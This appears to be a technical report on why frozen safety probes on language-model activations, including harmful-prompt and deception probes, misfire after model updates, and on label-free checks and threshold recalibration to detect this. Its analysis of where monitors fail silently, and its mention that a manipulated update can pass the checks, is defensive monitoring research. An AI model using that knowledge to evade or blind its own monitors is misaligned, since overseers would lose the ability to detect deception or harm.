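Their explanation is that random noise often flips the sign of a score but doesn't systematically shrink its size, and confidence depends only on size.

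Sahoo and colleagues' formula for Gaussian drift adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the activation's 896 numbers. The squares of these errors add up, so the total length of the noise is about σ√896, or 30σ. Noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the original activation, so it rotates the activation by about arctan(30σ). Their abstract equates σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, which would make almost any update dangerous, but this conversion is correct only if σ is the length of the whole disturbance.

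| σ | Angle if σ is noise per coordinate | Angle if σ is total length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° |

The paper's signal-to-noise calculation also multiplies σ² by 896, which treats σ as the noise per coordinate. On that reading, the noise vector that made the classifier fail was more than half as long as the activation. At the largest σ, the noise vector was over four times as long as the signal.

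Sahoo and colleagues also simulated two other kinds of drift, for which σ = 0.02 really is small. It means a push of length 0.02 in one fixed direction, or a rotation of 1.8°. They report a similar collapse for all three kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the fixed push, because a uniform shift should leave the AUROC almost unchanged, even after rescaling to length 1. The code may have done something the formula doesn't describe. Until someone repeats the experiment, the claim that the type of drift hardly matters deserves little weight.

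Real updates also look much milder. Duan's worst monitor lost a median of 0.089 in AUROC, compared with about 0.35 here. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured barely affected the ranking, though the angles aren't strictly comparable because Tsatsos measured one direction shared by all prompts. Sahoo and colleagues' Gaussian noise differs for every comment, so no realignment could undo it, whereas an update applies one function to all prompts. Sahoo and colleagues also report that instruction tuning makes toxicity harder to detect, but their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their tuned model had 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

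The simulation still shows that confidence can be a very poor estimate of accuracy. The classifier was close to calibrated at the start, so its accuracy must have been around 85%. Difference of confidences would then have estimated its accuracy after the drift at about 73%, more than 20 points too high.

Average confidence would have worked rather well as an alarm. Confidence in a two-class verdict lies between 0.5 and 1, so the standard error of its mean over 2,000 comments is at most about 0.6 percentage points. An operator who had stored the old average and re-scored the same comments would have seen a fall of 12 points, far beyond chance. Only someone who looked at the 73% by itself and thought it healthy would have missed the failure. The simulation can't provide a false-alarm rate, since harmless updates may move the average too. A damaging update may also raise the average, as the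 fail-open example shows.

### Confidence estimates on real shifts, 2025 and 2026

ATC has been less reliable in newer tests than in the 2022 results. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, measured how well twelve label-free quantities track the accuracy of a fixed image classifier across many test sets. ATC and difference of confidences did well on two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C, but were less reliable on two others for some types of network. The nuclear norm, which is high when the predictions are both confident and spread across the classes, gave the best results.

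That improvement probably won't transfer to a deception probe, which has two classes and should assign nearly every case to one of them. Deng and colleagues found that such measures can work poorly when the classes are severely imbalanced.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) used ATC to pick the best of 21 vision-language models without labels. The chosen model's average regret (its extra error compared with the best available model) ranged from 0.4 to 14.7 percentage points, depending on the type of test set.

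*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) shows most clearly how far confidence lags behind accuracy. It compared 25 language models' decisions in English with their decisions on the same items in other languages. Over 325 pairs of model and language, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8, so difference of confidences would have reported about half of the loss. Confidence fell too little in 301 of the 325 pairs. On reasoning items, however, both fell by 1.4 points and the method would have worked. An operator would need labels to learn whether their items were the kind on which it works.

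These models judged their own answers. Probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct are closer to the monitors in this report, and their labels are easy to check. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on early checkpoints of a model and ran them on later ones, so the model itself changed. The probes remained useful and cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes.

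Much of this success depended on the type of probe. On one checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, a small network that read many layers reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe. An accuracy estimate needs the average predicted success rate on a later checkpoint to be right, which a good AUROC doesn't show.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), probes trained on English questions could still rank many questions in other languages by the model's chance of success, but the same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages.

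In *Shared Doubt* (2026), the probes' calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate, probably because the balance of right and wrong answers was then similar. If the same holds for updates, a probe's confidence is least trustworthy when the model's accuracy has changed a lot, which is when the operator most needs it.

Good results on the old data don't show that a probe is robust either. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 correctness probes and tested them on progressively less familiar tasks. They scored the probes on how well they ordered answers by reliability, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With Llama-3.1-8B and short answers, two probe designs both scored 0.63 on familiar data. After training on a single dataset from a different task, one scored 0.32 and the other −0.36,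 worse than chance. Fresh linear probes still did well on each type of data, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

A much simpler signal, the probability the model gave its own answer, scored 0.57 without any training and beat nearly every probe once the task changed. But it was useless for long answers, scoring −0.01. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) also found that the average log-probability of the answer's tokens held up better than trained estimators when the questions changed. It attributes this to trained estimators learning which regions of the input space contain easy questions. A goal probe has no obvious equivalent, since a lie can be just as easy for a model to produce as the truth.

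The most extreme failure is in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), where a probe predicts whether a video-language model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On familiar data, the probe's confidence and accuracy differed by 10 to 14 points on average. On an outside benchmark, the gap was 81 points, and the probe was right 14% of the time at its old threshold. Choosing a new threshold with labels from that benchmark raised its accuracy to 87%. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, which suggests that the old threshold put nearly every case in one class and the new one put nearly every case in the other.

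Temperature scaling couldn't have repaired this probe, because it doesn't move any case across the threshold. Methods that estimate the new class frequencies wouldn't have helped either, because they start from the share of cases the probe flags, which the broken threshold had already distorted. Even the repair with labels improved accuracy only where the balance of classes had changed, and made it slightly worse elsewhere. An operator can't tell which situation applies without knowing how common the positive class now is, which for a goal probe means knowing how often the updated model intends to deceive.

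## Black-box shift detection on a probe's outputs

Under one assumption, the share of cases a probe flags is enough to work out how common the property has become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for months, then 5% in January. The classifier hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, and the clinic wants to know how many patients actually have pneumonia.

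The method assumes label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift. Here, this means that pneumonia may have become more common, but it makes the same marks on a lung in January as in August.

### From the flag rate to the class frequencies

If the inputs within a class look the same, a fixed classifier makes the same mistakes on them. Write p for the old data, q for the new data, y for the true class and ŷ for the classifier's verdict. Then

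q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

The left side is the share of new cases that the classifier puts in class i, which the operator can count without labels. The terms p(ŷ = i | y = j) make up the confusion matrix, which the operator measures on old labelled data. Each class then has one unknown, q(y = j), and one linear equation. Lipton and colleagues solve the equations by inverting the matrix and call the method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

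A probe has two classes, so the equation shrinks to

flag rate = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

where π is the share of cases that have the property, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

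Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the new data also appear in the old labelled data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. For a probe, invertibility means that TPR and FPR differ. The probe can be biased, badly calibrated or fairly inaccurate, but a weak probe gives a noisy estimate, because the formula divides any error in the flag rate by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a 1.2-point error in π. With a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, it becomes a 10-point error.

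The method fails if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language-model judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in an agent's transactions. In one of the paper's settings, the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true defect rate from such outputs.

### An alarm based on outputs

An operator who only wants to detect a shift can skip the inversion and test whether the outputs have changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of outputs has. Their experiments use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores and computes how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance.

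Only one direction of this result holds without the label-shift assumption. Because the classifier is fixed, a real change in its outputs always means that the data has changed, but the data can also change without affecting the outputs.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how well such tests work in practice. They took two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, making adversarial changes, or removing images of one class. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. The researchers then tested for a shift using between 10 and 10,000 images, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the share of shifts detected with each representation of the images. When a representation had several dimensions, they tested each one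 separately.

| What the test compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Features from a trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| A new classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Classifier's verdicts only | 22% | 46% | 57% |

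The classifier's probabilities worked best, even though most of these shifts violated the label-shift assumption. Its predicted labels worked worst with 1,000 images or more, which suggests testing a probe's scores rather than the number of inputs it flags. But the probabilities may have worked best partly because there were ten per image. A probe returns only one score, which doesn't change when the activations shift perpendicular to the probe's weights.

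Detecting a shift doesn't show that it lowers accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also tried COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, using one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test even detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, apparently because some of the sixes had a slightly different slant.

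This problem gets worse with more data. With 1,000 scores on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level reacts to a gap of about 6 percentage points, and with 100,000 it reacts to 0.6. Almost any model update moves the scores a little, so with enough prompts the test will nearly always fire. (Shire and Kim found that on stored benign prompts it caught nearly all the damaging updates but also went off for almost half of the harmless ones.)

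To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell old data from new, then have someone label the examples it most confidently classifies as new. They needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the examples. This method would suit a harmful-prompt probe, but for a goal probe it is difficult to get even one trustworthy label.

### Two readings of a rise in flags

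Suppose a probe has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and the property it detects occurs in 1% of cases. The probe then flags 5.85% of cases. After a model update, the probe flags 13.5%.

Under label shift, π = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, so the property has become ten times as common and two thirds of the flags are right. If the property instead still occurs in 1% of cases and the update has raised the false-positive rate to 12.7%, the flag rate is also 13.5%, but only one flag in fifteen is right.

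| Per 10,000 cases | Before the update | After, if the property spread | After, if false positives rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the property | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 12.7% |
| Flags | 585 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% | 87.3% |

A test on the flag rate would detect the rise in either case. With 1,000 cases before and 1,000 after, the rise is nearly six standard errors. But the test can't identify the cause or measure the probe's accuracy, and the two causes call for different responses. If the probe detects deception and deception has become more common, the operator should stop and investigate the model. If false positives have risen, the operator should raise the threshold. Raising it when deception has become more common would suppress hundreds of correct warnings.

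The flag rate can also stay the same while the probe fails. If the update makes the property five times as common but cuts the true-positive rate from 90% to 22%, the probe still flags 5.85% of cases. Counting flags can't detect this change, though a test on the full set of scores might.

The label-shift interpretation is hard to justify after an update because the proof requires a fixed classifier and a fixed distribution of inputs within each class. If x is the prompt, the classifier is the language model plus the probe, and the update has changed the model. If x is the activation, the classifier is the probe alone, which is fixed, but the update has changed the distributions of harmful and benign activations. In either case, the distribution of scores within each class changes, so the old confusion matrix no longer applies.

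Shire and Kim measured this change when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. A frozen probe's false-positive rate on the same kind of benign prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and its true-positive rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. Its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. If 1% of the traffic were harmful both before and after the replacement, the probe would now flag 15.8% of it. Using the old rates in the formula would then give an estimate of 38% harmful traffic.

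The formula can also give an estimate that is too low. After an update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its 1% target, and its true-positive rate fell from 74% to 37%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the estimate is then about −0.8%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero when they use the estimates to retrain a classifier. Doing that here would mean reporting no harmful prompts while the probe missed nearly two thirds of them. The negative value is a useful warning, though, because under label shift the flag rate can't be lower than the old false-positive rate. Unless the sample is small, a negative estimate therefore means that the label-shift assumption is false.

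Lipton and colleagues also describe a more general check, in which the operator reweights the old labelled examples to match the estimated class frequencies, then compares their features with those of the new data. If label shift holds, the two should agree up to sampling error. A probe's owner could run this check on whole activations, but it would probably fail after most updates, which would rule out the estimate without providing a better one. Even if the check passed, the estimate could still be wrong for a goal probe, because the same activations could now correspond to different intentions.

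### Error rates borrowed from another model

The nearest measured parallel to a model update is in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which tested taking error rates measured on one model and reusing them for another. A judge model graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected its verdicts with the two-class formula. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected verdicts put it 13 points behind.

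The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mismatch. In maths, the two gaps were statistically indistinguishable, but the formula still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically level. Two versions of one model may differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but checking that requires labelled answers from both versions.

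*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested probes on a frozen image model when the blood-cell images came from a different scanner, which is close to the case of the replaced X-ray machine. Black-box shift estimation lowered the probes' class-averaged F1 score in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average. Lipton and colleagues recommended their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift doesn't hold, but this result is a good reason not to follow that advice after a model update.

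Newer estimators mostly improve the calculation but still assume that the inputs within each class don't change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and adjusts the class frequencies one example at a time. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) offers a Bayesian version, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives tighter confidence regions. If a model update breaks the assumption, a tighter region may be more likely to exclude the true value.

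An operator who runs a 5% test every day should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) avoids this problem with imaginary bets that the data have changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large profit is evidence of a shift no matter how often the operator checks. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses a related test to confirm a label shift that the analyst has specified in advance. These methods suit slow changes in traffic better than model updates, whose dates the operator often knows.

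Other methods are designed to react only to harmful shifts. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the classifier's errors and monitor its estimates. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models for the same purpose. An error estimator trained on old activations would itself be a frozen probe, with the same weakness as the probe it monitors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents a harmful-shift detector for tabular classifiers and lists a change in the relation between inputs and labels as undetectable without test labels.

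### Holding the prompts fixed

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data. They reproduce both kinds of change on old labelled data and find that separating them generally improves the estimate of current performance. For a probe, the language model is part of the pipeline, so an operator who has kept the old version can separate the two directly by running today's prompts through both versions. If the probe's flag rate is also 13.5% on the old model, the traffic has changed, and if it is 5.85%, the update is responsible.

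Methods that use only live traffic can't distinguish drift from a change in class frequencies. Shire and Kim tested a repair that moves the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. It worked when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the repair raised the threshold too far, as if drift had caused the extra flags, and the true-positive rate fell to between 20% and 32%. Black-box shift estimation makes the opposite error by counting drift as a change in class frequencies.

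Re-scoring a stored set of prompts avoids both mistakes for a harmful-prompt probe, because the prompts stay the same and any change in the scores must come from the update. Shire and Kim recommend doing this with benign prompts after every update, which takes one pass of about 1,000 prompts through the new model.

When a goal probe is run on a fixed prompt set, the inputs stay the same but the model's intentions can change. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that learned, during training on preferred and rejected answers, to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. If a deception probe's flag rate on a fixed set rises from 5.85% to 13.5%, the operator can rule out a change in users as the cause, but the model may be deceiving more often or the probe may be misreading it.

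Prompts on which deception is very unlikely can narrow this down. Suppose the operator re-scores ordinary requests, such as those for health tips that Cooney and colleagues used, and presumes that the model answers them honestly. The flags on these give a new false-positive rate. The true-positive rate remains unknown, but it can't exceed 1, so

π ≥ (flag rate − new FPR) / (1 − new FPR)

If the false-positive rate is still 5%, at least 8.9% of the cases in the fixed set involve deception, and the operator has a serious problem with the model. If it has risen to 12.7%, the lower bound drops to 0.9%. This doesn't rule out a serious problem, because the actual share could be much higher. If the true-positive rate were 20% at that false-positive rate, the same number of flags would mean that more than 10% of cases were deceptive.

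The calculation also assumes that the probe errs equally often on ordinary requests and on the honest cases in the fixed set, which Shire and Kim's results give some reason to doubt. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by about 17% on general benign prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which are worded to sound dangerous. The probe may similarly misread honest answers in situations that tempt a model to deceive, so the reference prompts should resemble those situations as closely as possible while still being ones the model can be presumed to answer honestly.

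## Label-free checks compared on released model updates

Shire and Kim compared several label-free checks on model updates that developers had released. For each pair of models, they trained a harmful-prompt probe on the older one and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the newer model without changing the probe or threshold. The labels describe the prompts, so they were still valid after each update. This let the researchers count the probe's errors and see which checks would have given a warning.

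The main comparison has 18 cells, each combining a pair of models with a dataset of prompts. Most of the nine cells in the first phase go from a base model to the chat version trained from it, such as Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the second phase, eight of the nine cells go from a model that already had some post-training to a new version or a later training stage.

Each probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Shire and Kim chose the layer using only the old model. The threshold depends partly on which benign prompts happen to be used to set it, so they averaged the results over 1,000 different splits of the benign prompts into one set for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

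### Error rates that moved in both directions

In 11 of the 18 cells, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more, which Shire and Kim count as damage. Eight of the nine first-phase cells and two second-phase cells failed closed, and one second-phase cell failed open. The table shows seven of the 18 cells. The first four rows use the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the last three use WildGuardMix.

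| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
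| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The first row shows the Mistral update that raised false positives from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 averages the ratios in the 1,000 splits, so it differs a little from the ratio of these two averages. On a service that receives a million benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 150,000. The fifth row shows the more dangerous failure, because the probe lost half its detections and raised fewer alarms than before.

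AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. Under Duan's criteria, a probe has failed if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and no cell comes near either threshold.

The count of 11 is less certain than the largest failures. Shire and Kim chose the two-fold cutoff after seeing their first scores, and in four of the ten fail-closed cells the ratio fell below 2 in some splits. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, only six cells were damaged.

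These results also don't establish that updates usually make probes fail closed. The first phase gave chat models prompts without their usual chat formatting, while the second phase included it. The phases also differ in their data and in how Shire and Kim picked the pairs, so the study can't establish why the first phase had so much more damage. When they repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, and chose the layers again, three cells failed open and none failed closed. The direction of failure can apparently depend on where the probe reads.

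All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. The problem isn't limited to linear probes, though, since a small neural network used as the probe failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cells.

### Sliding along the same curve

Lowering a probe's threshold gives more detections and more false positives. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. An update that adds the same amount to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so the operating point moves along the curve, but the curve and AUROC stay the same.

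In most of the damage, the true-positive and false-positive rates moved in the same direction. Both rose in all ten fail-closed cells, and both fell in the fail-open cell. A check on AUROC can't detect this kind of shift, however large the test set is.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial scores. A uniform shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold then recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

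An operator therefore needs to know which failure has occurred before choosing a repair. Varshney suggests running the same inputs through both models and regressing the new scores on the old ones, which requires no labels. A pure shift changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, while a weaker signal should lower the slope.

Other studies show the same gap between ranking and threshold. Tsatsos judged probes reusable because their AUROC barely changed when the probes were moved from a base model to a successor. But on benign prompts that sound dangerous, the probes' false positive rate was 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on reasoning models distilled from them, at the default threshold of a 50% estimated probability of harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 72 cells in which a frozen harm probe kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995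 after fine-tuning. In 49 of them, the probe's frozen threshold was at most 60% accurate.

### Predicting the new rate from a mean and a spread

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities on the new one. Their two-moment model supposes that the update only shifts and stretches the distribution of benign scores, so that an old score x becomes

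new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The frozen probe flags the prompt if the new score is at least T, the old threshold. Solving for x gives

x ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁

The right-hand side is an effective threshold on the old scores. The update has the same effect on the false-positive rate as keeping the old model and moving the threshold to this value.

If the benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. If an update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, and the scores remain normal, the same threshold is (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 4.8% of them.

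| New mean | New standard deviation | Effective threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.83 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.11 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.66 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.66 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the average benign score rises towards the threshold, but the false-positive rate falls by more than half because the scores are less spread out. An operator who monitored only the average would expect the false-positive rate to rise.

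The example also helps explain why fewer cells were damaged at the 5% target. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the old scores, but about 15% after the scores shift to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The rate triples, whereas at the 1% target it nearly quintuples, because the same shift has a larger relative effect further out in the tail. Operators of safety probes usually want their thresholds far out in the tail.

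Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its evaluation scores. The model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered the nine updates at several layers. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate hardly moved in 41 of those cells. In the 22 where it did move, the model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only a shift, without a change in spread. Among the 120 first-phase cells where the rate moved, the figures were 86% and 27%, so the change in spread clearly matters.

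The model explains these changes after the fact, since it takes its mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it is meant to match. To turn it into a warning, Shire and Kim compute the two numbers on the stored benign prompts that set the threshold, and test the warning on other benign prompts. Their estimated-rate check also replaces the actual scores with a normal curve:

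G = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Z is a standard normal variable, so the numerator is the estimated new false-positive rate and the denominator is the estimated old one. The alarm goes off if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, G is about 4.8. Real scores aren't normally distributed, but taking the ratio should cancel part of the error if both curves have similar errors in the tail.

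### Which checks found the damage

Shire and Kim compared the checks on the nine first-phase cells at every layer they had evaluated, which gave 156 layer cells. On average, about 103 of these were damaged.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flags on stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on their scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
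| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule built from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule did worst, although it is the only check here that uses harmful prompts with stored labels. The others use only benign prompts and are sensitive to where the scores lie.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed the fewest damaging updates, but it also reacts to changes in scores far below the threshold, which don't affect the false-positive rate. How much its false alarms matter depends on how common damaging updates are. Suppose 20 of 100 updates are damaging. At the rates in the table, the estimated-rate check would raise about 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would raise about 19 correct alarms and 37 false ones.

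ATC, which estimates accuracy from the share of confident verdicts, missed more than half of the damage. But it ranked a random damaged cell above a random undamaged one 96.5% of the time, slightly more often than the estimated-rate check did (95.2%). Its alarm level was therefore poorly set, and a better one might make it competitive. Choosing that level would require a collection of past updates with known outcomes.

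An operator can count the flags directly or estimate their rate from the scores. At a 1% target, a count on 1,000 stored prompts depends on only about ten flags, and chance alone typically changes that number by about three. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, but it assumes a normal curve. With this many prompts, the two methods are about equally good. With 200 prompts, the count would depend on about two flags, and Shire and Kim found that the estimated rate then separated damaged from undamaged cells better.

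These percentages have no confidence intervals, and the count of 156 cells overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the cells are neighbouring layers of the same few models and tend to fail together. Performance also varied between updates. The estimated-rate check caught only about one of three damaged layers in the base-to-chat update of Qwen2.5, and it flagged two of the three undamaged layers in the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. All nine cells come from the phase in which the main failures were all rises in false positives, so this comparison is weaker evidence about updates that make a probe fire less often. Shire and Kim also found that a deliberately manipulated update can pass such checks.

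Another check is to compare the two models' activations directly, but the probe's false-positive rate can rise sharply even when the activations are similar. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of this similarity, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same prompts' activations form a similar pattern in both models. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, CKA never fell below 0.918.

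CKA misses this damage partly because it subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the models, which removes any uniform shift, and combines all directions in the activation space, although the probe uses only one. A small change along that direction can cause many false positives without changing the overall pattern much.

Each check's result applies only to prompts like the ones it used. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a Python process, up from 5.3% before the update. An operator whose stored set contained only everyday requests would have seen a problem but underestimated how often the probe now flagged prompts of this kind.

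### A new threshold restores only one of the two error rates

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest fix is to choose a new threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It required no new labels or changes to the probe's weights.

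The new threshold is set using only benign scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the probe will still catch harmful prompts. How many it catches depends on how far their scores overlap with the highest benign scores on the new model. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, re-setting the threshold cut false positives from 15% to 1% and detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the old model's 39.6%. With the other dataset, detection fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after re-setting the threshold. In the remaining seven cells, detection stayed close to the old level or rose.

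None of the nine cells had failed open, so these results don't show how much detection a lower threshold would have recovered after the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2.

Developers of other security software already recalibrate this way. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method at Cisco AI Defense for detectors that are retrained often. The company retrains them because attacks change quickly, while benign inputs stay comparatively stable. The method uses benign samples to recalibrate every score, so that a given score keeps the same false-positive rate from one release to the next. In Berlin's test, the actual false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its nominal value for rates from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at a rate of 0.01%. A rate that low requires far more than 1,000 benign samples, since only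 one in 10,000 should reach the threshold.

Checking the false-positive rate and re-setting the threshold can use the same pass of prompts through the new model. The owner of a harmful-prompt probe could therefore re-set the threshold after every update, without waiting for the check to show a problem. If an update changed nothing, the threshold would stay the same. If the owner does this, the check is mainly useful as a record of how much each update disturbed the probe.

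Two more ambitious repairs were less reliable at the threshold. Realignment kept AUROC high, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 18 cells with a ridge-regression map, and in 10 of the 18 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Duan's finding that realignment repairs a probe's ranking may well hold, but the operator still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards and probably reset the threshold.

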